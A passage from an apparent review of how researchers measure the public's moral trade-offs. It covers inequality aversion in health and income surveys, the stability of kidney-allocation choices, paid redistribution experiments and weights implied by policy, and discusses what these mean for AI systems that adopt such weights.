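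Cooper and colleagues also want limits, such as human rights, that an AI system may not cross for any gain in the total. They present this as an ethical position that their findings don't change, and the survey answers don't provide evidence for it. In the gamble with deaths, everyone started at 2. The median participant accepted a policy that would raise 99 people in 100 to 4 and kill the other one. About three-quarters of those who reached a decision accepted a death rate of at least 1 in 1,000. Some participants refused even at one in a million, and a few left gambles unfinished because choices about death made them uncomfortable, so a minority may believe in such a limit. A system whose rule came from the majority's answers would have no absolute protection for life.

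Their last recommendation is that no system that needs these weights should operate without human supervision, "certainly not at the present time, and perhaps never". The survey didn't mention AI, so it can't show what people think about supervising it. A better argument for the recommendation is that the estimates are unstable. The same societal answers imply that the public would give up 1.76 points of average life satisfaction for equality if the analyst uses the median, but 0.92 if the analyst uses the mean. A system using one of these numbers could not detect from the survey that the other was equally available.

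## Tests of whether people's answers are stable and understood

Most of the surveys so far asked each person once. A designer who builds the results into an AI system assumes that people understood what they were choosing and would answer similarly next week. Researchers can test stability by repeating a question, and understanding by changing only its explanation or wording. The most thorough repeat tests are about allocating kidneys. They involve trade-offs, because giving a kidney to one patient means withholding it from another, but they don't produce an α.

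### The same patients, up to twenty times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Each session had 60 such pairs, and participants could complete ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs appeared in every session, once each in the first of two studies and twice each in the second. The researchers kept swapping the patients' positions and reordering their features, which made the repeats harder to recognise.

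In one of the hard choices, patient A would gain 25 years of life, has two elderly dependants, has waited five years for a kidney and could work 10 hours a week after a transplant. Patient B would gain 20 years, has one dependant, has waited seven years and could work 30 hours a week. Participants picked A 63% of the time.

Boerstler and colleagues asked people to choose between the same two patients repeatedly, and measured response stability as the share of times a person gave their more common answer. Someone who chose patient A eight times out of ten was 80% stable. They analysed the participants who had answered at least 300 questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second. In the second study, average stability was between 86% and 88% on the three disputed pairs, and at least 99% on the three pairs where nearly everyone agreed. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed their answer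 on any of the six pairs.

A figure of 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because the measure can't fall below 50% and someone who flipped a coin 20 times would score 59% on average. If a person picks the same patient 86% of the time, with each answer independent of the others, she will give different answers in about a quarter of repeat tests (2 × 0.86 × 0.14 = 24%).

Haste doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. In the second study, a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated pairs they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. They also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. For one of the disputed pairs, those answers took 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 seconds for the usual choice. The number of differences between the patients didn't explain much either, since the patients in one undisputed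 pair differed in all five features and answers were still 99% stable.

People's answers were less stable when they gave the two patients similar priority. Boerstler and colleagues estimated from each person's answers how much weight that person gave each feature, then added the weights to get a priority score for each patient. On the disputed pairs, the rank correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.54.

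Pardeshi and colleagues considered this kind of error the most natural, and it makes α harder to estimate. Easy questions reveal little about α because people with very different values would answer them the same way. The informative questions are those near the point of indifference, where answers are least stable. Becquey and colleagues' halving search moves closer to that point with every question, so its last answers would be the least consistent.

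Some of this instability may not be error. Boerstler and colleagues point out that a person who is indifferent between two patients can choose differently each time without changing her view. Her choice still matters to the patients, though, and a system trained on one session would treat what she chose that day as a preference.

### Comparing a person's rule from day to day

The repeated pairs cover very few of the possible cases, so Boerstler and colleagues also compared the decision rules behind each day's answers. They trained a model on one person's answers from one session and another on the same person's answers from a different session. Both models then predicted a choice for each of the 5.76 million possible pairs of patients in the second study. These are the results for random forests, which combine many decision trees:

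| Models compared | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Separate sessions of one person | 79.6% |
| Separate sessions of a simulated respondent with a fixed rule | 88.6% |
| Different people | 73.4% |

The simulated respondent always favours the patient who has waited longer, and breaks ties by dependants, years gained, obesity and working hours, in that order. This rule never changes, but the models still disagree on 11.4% of pairs because a single session's answers are not enough to learn it exactly. For real people, the disagreement is about 9 percentage points higher. Some of that difference may also come from the method, because a consistent but more complicated rule would be harder to learn from so few answers.

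Boerstler and colleagues find it surprising that people agree with themselves only slightly more than with others, but their comparison makes people look less consistent than they are. To compare different people, the researchers trained each model on all of one person's sessions. These models had several times as much data as the single-session models used to compare people with themselves. Models trained on more data contain less random variation and so tend to agree more. If every model had been trained on one session, agreement between different people would probably have been below the reported 73.4%.

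### Change of mind or random error

In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the test with more people and asked why answers change. Two answers to the same question aren't enough to tell a change of mind from a lapse of attention, but an AI system should arguably follow the change of mind and ignore the lapse.

Of 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three of the five sessions, and the analysis covers only those 404. Sessions were about two days apart on average. Each session presented 60 pairs of kidney patients, described by eight features that included past violent crimes and drinking habits. Six pairs appeared twice in every session. In the easiest of these, most features favoured the same patient, while in the hardest, four features favoured each patient.

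Participants departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time on average, depending on the pair. Someone who completed three sessions saw each pair six times, and if they had flipped a coin each time, they would still have made their usual choice 66% of the time on average. The least stable pair, at 80%, is therefore less than halfway from coin flipping to perfect consistency. People who return for several sessions are likely to be more conscientious than those who drop out, so the general public's answers may be less stable.

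Researchers can distinguish random errors from changes of mind by repeating a pair within a session. Suppose a participant has fixed views but picks patient A only 80% of the time because of random errors. Two of her answers will differ 32% of the time, whether they are minutes or days apart. If she instead makes no errors but changes her mind between the second and third sessions, her answers will always match within a session and differ only between the first two sessions and later ones.

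Keswani and colleagues instead mainly fitted a model to each person's answers in each session and tracked how the models changed. They measured the agreement between two models, corrected for chance, so 80% agreement counts as 0.6 if chance alone would give 50%. Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests some real change, because random errors alone would not depend on the time between sessions.

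They then divided the participants into four groups, based on whether their answers to the repeated pairs were stable and whether their fitted models were stable.

| Answers | Fitted model | People | How the model changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | 147 | relied more and more on the most important feature |
| stable | unstable | 49 | did the same, but began with more features |
| unstable | stable | 55 | used many features throughout |
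| unstable | unstable | 153 | used many features and shifted weight among them |

The researchers split the sample at the median on each measure, so about half of the participants would count as unstable no matter how consistent everyone was. The group sizes therefore don't show how common instability is.

The groups don't cleanly separate changes of mind from errors either. People who used fewer features over time may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired. In the last group, the measured shift in weights grew from session to session, but the measure adds up the squared changes between sessions, so it can never fall. Even a person with fixed views would show a growing total if random errors affected her answers. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone's answers changed, and need to ask people for their reasons.

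Instability also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained neural networks on 80% of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. One type of network had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the group with unstable answers and models than for the group where both were stable. The difference was 5 points for GPT-2, an older language model that they trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 did worse than the first type of network for all four groups.

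If a person's choice on a difficult pair varies at random, even a perfect model of her views will sometimes predict it wrongly, so a high error rate doesn't mean that the network has learned the wrong values. In the least stable group, networks trained on one session got worse at predicting later answers in three of four tests, which is better evidence of changing views than a high error rate. The decline was at most a few percentage points over about a week.

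People can give stable answers without understanding the rule they follow. Participants who completed all five sessions then scored how much each feature had influenced them. People with stable answers gave the scores that differed most from the models fitted to their choices. They said they had considered more features than their choices reflected.

### Thresholds instead of weights

Many models of moral choice assume that people give each feature a weight and add up the results. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) tested this by interviewing 20 people in the US while they made three kidney decisions. Two of the decisions used pairs on which Boerstler and colleagues' participants had often changed their answers.

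When asked which of five descriptions matched their thinking, many interviewees picked the one about adding up weighted features. But they couldn't say what the weights were, and the reasons they gave for their choices often didn't fit this description. Half of them used thresholds or other rules that a simple weighted sum can't represent. Some cared whether a patient had dependants but not whether there were one or two, because "the suffering is enormous in both situations". Others ignored time on the waiting list until it reached about five years, when they thought the danger to the patient increased. Two interviewees counted children only if the children or the patient were young, so the weight on one feature depended on another.

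One interviewee compared years of life gained first, and looked at dependants only if the years were close. This sounds reasonable, but it can lead to circular choices. Suppose a difference of up to five years counts as close, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years gained | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 20 | 0 |
| Ben | 16 | 1 |
| Cal | 12 | 2 |

Ben beats Ann because their years are close and he has a dependant. Cal beats Ben for the same reason. But Ann beats Cal, because eight years is too large a difference to ignore. No set of scores can reproduce these three choices, since Cal would need a higher score than Ben, Ben than Ann, and Ann than Cal. A social welfare function also gives each outcome a score, so it can't represent this rule whatever its α. A person applying the rule could still be stable, giving the same three answers every day.

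Twenty interviews are too few to show how often this happens, and the reasons people give aloud may not be what produced their choices. A weighted sum may also predict most choices well even if nobody is computing one, which may be enough for a designer who only needs predictions in ordinary cases. The mismatch between the formula and how people choose becomes a problem in cases unlike those in the survey, because the formula keeps adding value for each extra dependant, while some respondents would give no extra weight after the first.

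During the interviews, four people changed their minds about which features mattered. One first said that the hours a patient could work should be irrelevant, but talking about the choice led this person to use them as a sign of quality of life. A survey with no questions about reasons would have recorded only the earlier opinion.

### What a video and a slider changed

Cookson, Ali and colleagues (2018), in *E-learning and health inequality aversion*, tested how explaining a trade-off question more fully affects people's answers. They used the English survey's seven choices between health programmes. In earlier studies with similar questions, many people had refused any trade between total health and equality. Cookson and colleagues suspected that some of these people had thought only about the gap between rich and poor and overlooked the total.

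They recruited 60 people in York for two events in 2014 and analysed the answers of 59. About half, chosen at random, filled in the questionnaire on paper. The others used a spreadsheet with a slider that showed how each choice would affect total health and the gap. Everyone then watched an animated debate between characters with different views, including one who wanted the largest total and one who wanted equality, and answered the questions again.

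The table groups people by how they answered. Those who put equality first gave no weight to gains for the richest fifth, or would have accepted less health to narrow the gap.

| Questionnaire | Put equality first | Accepted some trade | Chose the largest total or favoured the rich | Median α | Weight on the poorest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, before the video | 76% | 24% | 0% | none | none |
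| Paper, after the video | 21% | 76% | 3% | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| Slider, before the video | 23% | 33% | 43% | 5.4 | 2.6 |

The slider result is the stronger evidence because it compares randomly assigned groups, although their conditions also differed in other ways. The slider group worked individually in a computer room after a tutorial, while the paper group could talk in small groups. The fall from 76% to 21% was measured in the same people before and after the video. Nobody answered the paper questionnaire twice without seeing the video, so some of the change may come from discussion or from having a second try.

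Only part of the result suggests that the later answers are a better measure rather than just a different opinion. Although one method used arguments and the other used feedback, both reduced the share who put equality first to almost the same level. This suggests that many people who put equality first on paper had not thought about total health. An extreme answer to this questionnaire means choosing worse health for both rich and poor, and some people may well have chosen that without noticing.

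The two methods led to different answers overall. After the video, 37% of the slider group still chose the largest total or favoured the rich, compared with 3% of the paper group. The median weight was 2.6 with the slider and 7.0 on paper. If both methods had only removed confusion, the answers should have been similar. At least one method must therefore have pushed people in some direction, unless chance or the other differences between the groups explain the gap.

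Cookson and colleagues identify several possible biases. The slider started at the end of the scale that favoured the rich, and people may have stayed close to it. In the video, the most egalitarian character was labelled "Socialist", while a "pragmatic" character who combined the other views spoke last and longest. But the egalitarian character spoke first and was the only one to speak twice. Most people who answered on paper adopted the pragmatic character's position afterwards. The introductory talk about health inequality may also have prompted egalitarian answers in both groups.

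They do not claim that the later answers are closer to the truth, and this caution seems right. The experiment provides good evidence that the 76% figure was unreliable, but much weaker evidence for any particular replacement. A further test could change the order of the speakers and remove the labels, then question people again a month later. Answers that stayed the same throughout would be more likely to reflect people's considered views.

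The English α of 10.95 from the previous surveys also comes from people who had seen an e-learning video of this kind. Robson and colleagues mention the video as one possible reason their estimate was much lower than the 28.9 from an earlier study with the same basic questionnaire. McNamara and colleagues list the corresponding weights as about 7 and 166. The studies differed in other ways too, so the video may explain only part of the gap.

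### Wording and order

The description of a health gap can change how people judge it. *Why are socioeconomic health inequalities unacceptable?* reports two experiments with 1,321 people in the UK and the US. Participants found differences in life expectancy least acceptable when the stated cause was income, education, social class or neighbourhood, and most acceptable when it was lifestyle or genetics. The stated cause also affected how far participants thought the gap was inevitable or open to change, and these beliefs accounted for most of the drop in acceptability under the four social explanations.

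Participants only judged whether the gap was acceptable, so the experiments don't show how much health they would have given up to close it. The effect also isn't clearly an error, since someone who thinks people are partly responsible for their lifestyles has a reason to mind a gap less when lifestyle is the cause. Neutral wording can't remove the effect, because respondents who aren't told the cause may assume one. It would be better to state the cause that applies where the system will operate.

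Other changes, such as asking a question online instead of in person, shouldn't affect people's answers. Ali, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2017), in *How robust are value judgements of health inequality aversion?*, note that researchers usually ask abstract questions about unrealistically large reductions in inequality, and typically ask them face to face. They set out to test whether the results hold for realistic programmes and anonymous online surveys. McNamara and colleagues record the study's estimates of α as 10.87 or more, which means a weight on the worse-off group of at least 6.8, with no upper limit. This makes it clear that people favour the worse-off group, but a designer still wouldn't know what weight to use.

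The order of the questions also affects people's answers, as Hurley and colleagues found in Ontario. The standard health questionnaire is more vulnerable to this than their survey, because each α depends on all seven answers and programme B gets worse at every step. Someone who has chosen B four times may choose it again out of habit, which would raise her α. Starting half of the respondents with the least favourable version of B would show whether this happens.

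Shimamoto and colleagues expect the standard questions to have framing effects "of unknown magnitude". They also suspect that respondents think in categories and pay little attention to the numbers. Someone who thinks this way might answer every question by the rule "help the poor". Her answers would be perfectly stable in a repeat test, but her α would not measure how much total health she would give up.

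### Errors that average out and biases that don't

Averaging over many people largely cancels out random errors, because they raise some answers and lower others, but it does not remove a bias that pushes most answers the same way.

Suppose that everyone in a country would really give up 2.5 years of total health to help the poorest fifth, which corresponds to a weight of 2.6 in the health questionnaire. Suppose also that their answers contain random errors with a standard deviation of 2 years. A single answer is then almost useless, but the average of 400 answers has a standard error of 2/√400, or 0.1 years, and the average of 10,000 has a standard error of 0.02 years.

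Now suppose the wording also makes each person's answer a year too high. As more people respond, the average approaches 3.5 years, which corresponds to a weight of 6.9. With 10,000 respondents, the estimate is still a year too high, but its narrow margin of error makes it look more trustworthy.

Asking people the same question again can reveal random variation in their answers, and also bias if the bias changes between askings. In *Test-retest reliability of willingness to pay* (2006), interviewers asked a random sample of people three times in five weeks how much they would pay for an imaginary intervention. Individual answers were only moderately reliable, and the average also shifted between the first and second interviews. A larger sample would have reduced the effect of the individual variation but could not have shown which of the two averages to use. Answers to trade-off questions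 could shift in the same way, though this study wasn't about inequality.

Random errors cancel out if the researcher averages people's answers, but they can create a bias if the researcher converts each answer into a weight first. Suppose two people would each really give up 3 years, which corresponds to a weight of 3.7, but they answer 2.5 and 3.5. Their answers average 3, which is correct. If the researcher converts the answers into weights first, they become 2.6 and 6.9, which average 4.75. This average is too high because the weight rises faster and faster as the sacrifice grows.

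Averaging doesn't correct percentages either. If 80% of people really prefer programme B but each person gives the wrong answer 15% of the time, the survey will show 71% support (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.71), however many people respond. Asking the same people twice would help. Their two answers would differ about 25% of the time, and the researcher could use this to work out the error rate and correct the 71%, assuming that errors are independent and equally common on both sides.

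Group size also matters for Boerstler and colleagues' disputed kidney cases. In one case, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, and the researchers warn that unstable answers make it hard to be sure that people really prefer A. That is true with 52 participants, but several thousand could settle the question even if each answered only once, provided the errors were random. When an AI system learns from a single evaluator, such as the manager of ARMMAN's call service, there are no other people's answers to cancel out a mistake, so the designer would have to ask the manager the same questions on several days.

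Repeating a question cannot reveal a bias that is the same each time. To find one, researchers have to give different versions of the question to randomly chosen groups, as Cookson and colleagues did with the slider and the paper questionnaire. The answers can differ enough to change a decision. In the English bowel cancer programme, the preferred option is to send reminders to everyone if α is below 8, and to target people on low incomes if it is above 8. The median α was 5.4 in the slider group and 10.9 in the paper group after the video.

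## Choices with real money and decisions already taken

Nobody carried out the choices respondents made in the surveys so far, so respondents could favour the poor without taking anything from anyone. People may choose differently when their choices take effect, a difference economists call hypothetical bias. Researchers can check for it by paying out real money according to participants' choices, or by working out which value weights would justify decisions that governments have already taken. Paid experiments mainly test the answers about income, since researchers can hand out money but not healthy years or points of life satisfaction.

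### Moving money between strangers

In *Who Should Get Money?*, Capozza and Srinivasan (2024) asked about 4,000 Americans to act as "Social Architects", who move money between other people. Each Architect saw pairs of real people and knew little about them beyond their after-tax incomes, which ranged from $8,000 to $500,000. Both people in a pair started with $1,500. The Architect chose between a balanced change, which took $500 from the richer person and gave $500 to the poorer one, and an unbalanced change, which took more and gave more.

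Suppose the two people have incomes of $35,000 and $70,000. An Architect rejects an unbalanced change that takes $1,125 and gives $875, but accepts one that takes $1,050 and gives $950. Compared with the balanced change, she won't take an extra $625 to give an extra $375, but she will take an extra $550 to give an extra $450. Capozza and Srinivasan assume that she is indifferent halfway between, at an extra $587.50 taken for an extra $412.50 given. A dollar to the poorer person then counts 587.5/412.5, or 1.42, times as much as a dollar to the richer one, and

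α = ln(1.42) / ln 2 ≈ 0.51

Each Architect made four choices for each of six pairs of recipients, and each choice determined the next one offered. One recipient appeared in all six pairs, so the researchers could work out relative weights for all seven incomes. They estimated α from how fast the logarithm of the weight falls as the logarithm of income rises. At the end, they carried out one randomly chosen decision by one randomly chosen Architect, so each participant had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving any money.

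Across all versions of the experiment, the average α was 0.34. Under Capozza and Srinivasan's formula, a person with twice the income of another therefore gets a weight of 0.79, although they report it as 0.66. About 65% of Architects gave more weight to poorer people overall, and 35% gave more to richer people.

The task is a leaky-bucket question with real dollars, and its result is similar to those from leaky-bucket surveys. The result is far below the medians from questions about imagined societies, which are above 3. This difference doesn't show that those answers were insincere, because the researchers used real money for only one kind of question.

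The task's results can also be misleading for people who object to taking money from anyone. The unbalanced change always takes more than the balanced one, so an Architect who wants to take as little as possible appears to favour the rich. About 5% chose the balanced change every time, even when it denied the poorer person an extra $950 to spare the richer one $50. Another 10% always chose the unbalanced change, even when it took an extra $950 to give an extra $50.

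Many of the others didn't follow the isoelastic formula either. For three-quarters of Architects, the weights both rose and fell as income increased, whereas the formula allows only one direction. Capozza and Srinivasan argue that the answers weren't random, because random choices would have spread the individual αs evenly over the possible range. But each α combines answers about six pairs, so random choices would mostly cancel out and produce values near zero. The average α is clearly above zero, which is better evidence against pure guessing.

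### What payment changed

In 2022, Capozza and Srinivasan randomly assigned 997 people either to real decisions about real recipients or to the same decisions about imaginary ones. The average α was 0.53 with real money and 0.76 without it. The hypothetical answers therefore overstated aversion to inequality, but both groups favoured the poor.

This difference is large enough to change some decisions. Suppose the richer household in the home-insulation scheme would save twice as much as the poorer one, instead of three times as much. The choice then flips at an α of 0.63, so the paid answers favour the richer household and the hypothetical answers favour the poorer one.

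The size of the bias is less certain than these averages suggest, because the researchers reweighted the answers to match the US population. Only 14% of the 2022 participants had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of Americans, so the reweighting gave a few people a lot of influence on the result. Before reweighting, α was 0.58 with real money and 0.67 without it, a gap of 0.09 instead of 0.23.

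Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the gap. People making hypothetical decisions finished slightly faster, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and they were no more likely to choose the same option every time. They may have found it easier to take money from an imaginary rich person. Real stakes can also distort choices, because a participant who feels responsible for the outcome may avoid an unequal result that she would accept if someone else had chosen it.

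### Other changes to the task

Some changes to the task affected the estimates more than payment did. All versions in this table used real money except the one labelled hypothetical.

| Version | α, reweighted | α, unweighted |
|---|---|---|
| 2021, money taken from the richer person | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| 2021, same payments described as gains | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 2021, money taken, everyone compared with a person on $500,000 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
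| 2021, gains, everyone compared with a person on $500,000 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| 2022, real money | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 2022, hypothetical | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 2022, income brackets shown instead of exact incomes | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 2022, income brackets, and the participant could be a recipient | 0.46 | 0.38 |

Showing income brackets lowered α from 0.53 to 0.07, about twice the effect of removing the money. Capozza and Srinivasan point out that participants may have imagined different incomes within a bracket, such as $375,000 or $2 million for the top one. This makes the estimate harder to interpret but seems unlikely to explain such a large fall. When participants could receive money themselves, α rose to 0.46, which suggests that self-interest affected their choices.

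People seem reluctant to take money away from others, but this explains only a tiny part of the gap between leaky-bucket and imagined-society estimates. In the versions described as gains, participants chose between two pairs of payments, such as $2,000 for the poorer person and $1,000 for the richer one, instead of taking money from the richer person. α rose from 0.37 to 0.51, although the payments were the same in both versions. This reluctance might have a larger effect on choices about taxing a whole population than on choices about a single pair of strangers.

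The values in the $500,000 versions are low partly because the method limits how far apart the weights in any pair can be. An Architect who always chooses the unbalanced change reaches the same limit in every pair, so everyone below $500,000 gets the same weight. Her α is then 0.57, whereas the same answers give 2.25 when the common recipient earns $70,000.

For their main estimate, Capozza and Srinivasan use the medians from the two 2021 versions with the $70,000 recipient and the 2022 version with real money, which give a range of 0.3 to 0.6 for α. There are reasons for leaving out the other versions, but a designer should not treat this range as the limits of what a paid experiment could find.

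### Political views and the validation test

Republicans had an α about 0.24 lower than Democrats and independents, though they still favoured the poor on average. People with incomes above the sample median of $32,700 had an α about 0.16 lower than those below it. By contrast, Cooper and colleagues found no detectable link with political views in the life-satisfaction gambles.

Capozza and Srinivasan also report that participants gave extra weight to recipients with incomes like their own, especially if the participants were poor. But the calculation doesn't subtract the extra weight that participants in general gave the poorest recipient. Part of the apparent preference for people with similar incomes could therefore be a preference for the poor.

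To validate the weights, the researchers tested whether they predict support for government redistribution. In 2022, the correlation was 0.37, so differences in α accounted for about 14% of the variation in support. α predicted support about as well as party affiliation did. In 2021, the researchers asked participants whether the government should do more to reduce income differences, on a scale from 1 to 7. Predictions based on α had a typical error of 2.06 points, almost the same as the 2.07 expected from guessing the average for everyone. Half of those participants had taken the $500,000 versions, which compress α and may have weakened the link.

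Other beliefs accounted for about half of the link in 2022, mainly the beliefs that inequality harms society and that taxing high earners hurts the economy. Neither belief has much to do with a single payment between two strangers, so some participants may have expressed their general view of redistribution instead of comparing the two people.

Capozza and Srinivasan (2025) have since registered a revised experiment, again titled *Who Should Get Money?*, that addresses several of these problems. The Architects choose whether to leave two people's money alone or take some from the richer person and give some to the poorer one. Half start with a choice that would take $700 and give $300, and the other half with one that would take $300 and give $700. This will show whether the starting point influences people, as it influenced the language models that Becquey and colleagues tested. Some participants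 must also pick the final incomes they prefer, and can't continue until their pick matches their original choice.

*Social Marginal Welfare Weights 2* (2025), a registry entry, plans to recruit 2,000 people and invite them all to repeat the task four weeks later. The kidney studies could show only whether people make the same choices again, but this experiment can also show whether their α stays the same. The entry was last updated in August 2025 and contains no results.

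### A questionnaire calibrated on paid choices

Paid experiments are expensive, so some researchers look for survey questions that predict how people behave in them. In *Measuring Hearts and Minds*, Epper and Mitrouchev (2025) had 502 American adults divide a few pounds between themselves and an anonymous person in each of 20 tasks, and paid them for one task. The participants also answered 34 candidate questions about altruism, comparing themselves with others, and inequality, including whether they were generally willing to redistribute resources to reduce inequality.

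A machine-learning model then selected the questions that best predicted the paid choices. Epper and Mitrouchev report that a small set of questions, suitably weighted, explains "a reasonably large proportion" of the differences in behaviour. This suggests that unpaid answers help predict how people behave when money is at stake, even if those answers are systematically too high or too low. A designer could use the same approach for value weights, by asking many people hypothetical questions and using a smaller group's paid choices to correct the answers.

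The existing questionnaire can't supply α, however, because the paid tasks measure how much people mind being ahead of or behind someone else. In one task, a participant could keep £6.60 and leave the other person £2.40, or keep £4.80 and leave £4.20. In the model that Epper and Mitrouchev use, a participant who chooses the second division minds each pound of being ahead at least as much as losing 50p.

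Another task asked participants to choose between two divisions of money. In the first, the participant got £4.80 and the other person £6.60. In the second, the participant got £4.20 and the other person £4.80. Someone who chooses the second gives up 60p to make the better-off person £1.80 poorer. An altruist would choose the first, as would anyone who follows the isoelastic formula, because the second leaves both people with less. The task measures a dislike of having less than someone else, and a designer would probably not want that dislike in an AI system that decides between other people.

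### Weights behind taxes and benefits

Governments also reveal value weights through their policies, which involve much larger sums. Suppose taking another $1 from high earners would provide only 80 cents for everyone else, because high earners would respond by earning less. A government that considers its tax rates exactly right must value that $1 to high earners as much as 80 cents to others, which implies a weight of 0.8 on high earners relative to everyone else.

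The calculation for benefits works the other way round. If a programme costs the government $1 but is worth only 80 cents to the people who receive it, a government that considers it barely worth funding must give them a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. Capozza and Srinivasan compared existing estimates of this kind for US taxes and transfer programmes with their own experimental results.

| Source of the weights | α | Weight on a person on $8,000, relative to one on $70,000 |
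|---|---|---|
| US income tax | 0.10 | 1.2 |
| US transfer programmes | 0.27 | 1.8 |
| Paid choices | 0.3–0.6 | 1.9–3.7 |
| Hypothetical version | 0.76 | 5.2 |
| Common assumption in research on optimal taxes | 1 | 8.8 |

Capozza and Srinivasan conclude that the public wants more redistribution than it gets. When they put the paid estimates into a standard model of optimal taxation, the average tax on an extra dollar of income was between 41% and 53%, compared with 28% at present. But the version with income brackets gave an α of 0.07, slightly below the estimate for the tax system. If they had relied on that version, they would have concluded that the public was roughly satisfied with current taxes.

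The policy estimates have weaknesses too, because they rely on economists' estimates of how strongly people respond to taxes and assume that the government chose its policy deliberately. A tax schedule may instead reflect lobbying, the greater influence of rich citizens, or outdated laws. The experiment also leaves out concerns that matter for real taxes, such as whether people trust the government to spend the money well. The two sets of weights could therefore differ even if politicians and the public valued everyone's gains in the same way.

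In *The Welfare of Nations*, Le Grand, Ragot and Rodrigues (2025) infer a social welfare function from taxes and public debt in France and the US. They treat it as a combination of different groups' views, weighted by each group's political power. Two countries whose citizens hold identical views can then have different policies because their political systems differ. They point out that an observer could mistake this for a difference in social preferences.

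### Who gains more and who counts more

A programme may favour a group because its members gain more from help or because officials give more weight to their gains. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2022), in *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value*, developed a method to separate these reasons. The method needs a ranking of who has priority and an experiment that shows how much different kinds of people gain.

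Suppose officials rank six households, three from group A and three from group B, and have money for four:

| Place in the ranking | Group | Gain from the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | 140 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | A | 150 each |
| 5 and 6 | B | 100 each |

The officials give a unit of gain to group A less weight than a unit to group B, and the programme helps all three A households but only one B household only because the A households gain more. The officials put A households that gain 150 ahead of B households that gain 100, so a unit of gain to group A must count at least 100/150, or 0.67, times as much as a unit to group B. They also put a B household that gains 140 ahead of A households that gain 150, so the weight on group A can be at most 140/150, or 0.93.

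With so few households, a single mistake in the ranking could reverse this conclusion. Björkegren and colleagues therefore use data on many households and allow for errors. They first apply machine learning to the experimental data to estimate each household's gain, then look for the weights that make the observed ranking most probable.

The range for group A's weight also depends on whether the officials value helping a household apart from the measured effects. If they place a value of 100 units on enrolling any household, the totals become 240, 250 and 200, and the range is then 0.80 to 0.96. Björkegren and colleagues estimate this extra value together with the weights.

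They applied the method to PROGRESA, a large anti-poverty programme in Mexico that ranked households for support. Indigenous households were more likely to get help, but they gained much more from it in consumption, child health and school attendance. After accounting for these gains, they found that the ranking gave indigenous households 11.7% less weight than other households.

The ranking gave extra weight to poorer, larger and less educated households. The weight fell by 0.14% for each 1% rise in income, so α is about 0.14. This probably understates how much the programme favoured the poor, because α here compares households that are alike in other ways. Each additional member raised a household's weight by 5.7%, and having a head with a high-school education lowered it by 32.8%.

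Björkegren and colleagues also asked Mexican residents hypothetical questions in 2021 about who should get help, and report that the answers implied similar weights. This is somewhat reassuring about hypothetical questions, but it doesn't test for hypothetical bias, because the officials who designed PROGRESA and the survey respondents were different groups making choices at different times. If respondents exaggerated their concern for the poor, the exaggeration would add to the real difference between the groups if officials cared less about the poor than the public does, and could hide it if officials cared more.

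The lower weight for indigenous households doesn't show that officials valued them less. The officials may not have known how much more these households would gain, and a ranking based on poverty alone could produce the same result. The method can also attribute a preference to the wrong characteristic. Björkegren and colleagues give the example of a racially biased official whose bias looks like a preference about income if the analyst leaves race out of the model.

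The result also depends on which outcomes the analyst includes, because the method assumes that officials place no value on the others. An official who cared only about schooling would have put richer households first, while one who cared only about health would have put indigenous households first.

An AI system trained to copy the PROGRESA ranking would reproduce the lower weight for indigenous households, whether that weight came from the officials' values or from missing information. If officials valued every household's gain equally but underestimated the gains of indigenous households, copying their decisions would repeat the error. A designer could instead give the system the measured gains and set the weights separately, which would move more indigenous households up the list.

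## AI systems built or tested on the public's trade-offs

Before 2020, three research projects, on self-driving car crashes, donated kidneys and donated food, turned people's answers about trade-offs into rules a computer could apply. The rules determined which people or organisations should come first, but none of the projects produced an α. Later experiments either let people choose a rule for an AI system directly or compared language models' trade-offs with people's.

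### A vote on self-driving cars

The Moral Machine, a website from the MIT Media Lab, asks visitors to choose which of two groups a self-driving car with failed brakes will kill. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) used 18.3 million of these choices, from 1.3 million people, to build a rule for how the car should choose.

They describe each outcome by 23 features, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many belong to each of 20 types, such as female doctor, male athlete or dog. They then estimate how much weight each visitor gives to each feature. If β is a visitor's list of weights, and x and z are the feature lists of the two outcomes, the chance that the visitor picks x is

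Φ(β · (x − z))

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. The chance is 50% when the weighted features balance, 84% when x is ahead by 1, and 98% when it is ahead by 2. A car in an emergency has no time to consult a million models, so the last step averages everyone's weights into one list. The car picks the outcome that scores highest on it.

Averaging gives more influence to visitors who answer consistently, because their weights are larger, so its result can differ from a vote. Suppose one visitor has a weight of 2 on sparing a child and two others have a weight of −0.9. The average is slightly above zero, so the rule spares the child, although a vote among the three would go the other way. But on 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged rule agreed with a vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time when there were two options.

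Both sides of that comparison rely on the fitted models, so the figure doesn't show that the rule agrees with the public. Visitors answered only about 14 questions each, fewer than the number of weights to estimate. In simulations with ten features, the method picked the right winner 84% of the time with 30 answers per voter and 92% with 100. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 may be too few, and point to later work that improves the predictions by assuming voters resemble one another.

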